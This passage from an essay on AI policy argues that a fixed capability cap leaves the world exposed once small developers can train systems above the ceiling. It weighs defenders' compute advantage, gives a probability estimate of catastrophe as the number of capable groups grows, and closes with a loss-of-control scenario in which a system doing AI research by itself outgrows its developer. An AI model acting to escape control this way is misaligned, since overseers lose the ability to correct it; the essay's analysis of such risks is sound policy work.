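Small developers may not matter much. By the time a university can train a given model, the leading developers have had one like it for years and can run vastly more copies. They can use those copies to find and fix security flaws, screen orders for dangerous DNA and develop vaccines. Societies deal with most dangerous technologies in roughly this way, and it's a good reason not to treat every small laboratory as a threat to the world. This approach may well be enough for fraud and much ordinary hacking, where defenders can tolerate some successful attacks.

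But the argument assumes that the leaders keep developing more capable systems. Under a fixed cap they stop at the ceiling, so a small developer that passes it has the most capable system in the world, and the leaders have only more copies of weaker ones. The extra copies might make up for a small difference in ability, but it's much less clear that they would make up for a large one. The leaders could resume development, but only if they noticed the newcomer in time.

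Defense can fail even when the latecomer's system is weaker. Scher and colleagues argue that some attacks will stay cheap and very hard to defend against, possibly including attacks with biological weapons. Even if defenders eventually win, attackers may have the tools for a period before the repairs are ready, as in Epoch AI's Firefox test.

The number of groups also matters. Suppose that defenders stop 99.9 percent of attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that each capable group makes one independent attempt. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 percent with ten groups and 63 percent with a thousand. Most groups would never try, but a hundredfold fall in cost could add many that might.

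Loss of control is an even harder problem, because it can happen without the developer intending any harm. A system that could do AI research by itself might not stay weak for long, even on a small developer's chips. The leaders' advantage in compute would slow its gains on them only if they were willing to use that compute to exceed the ceiling themselves.
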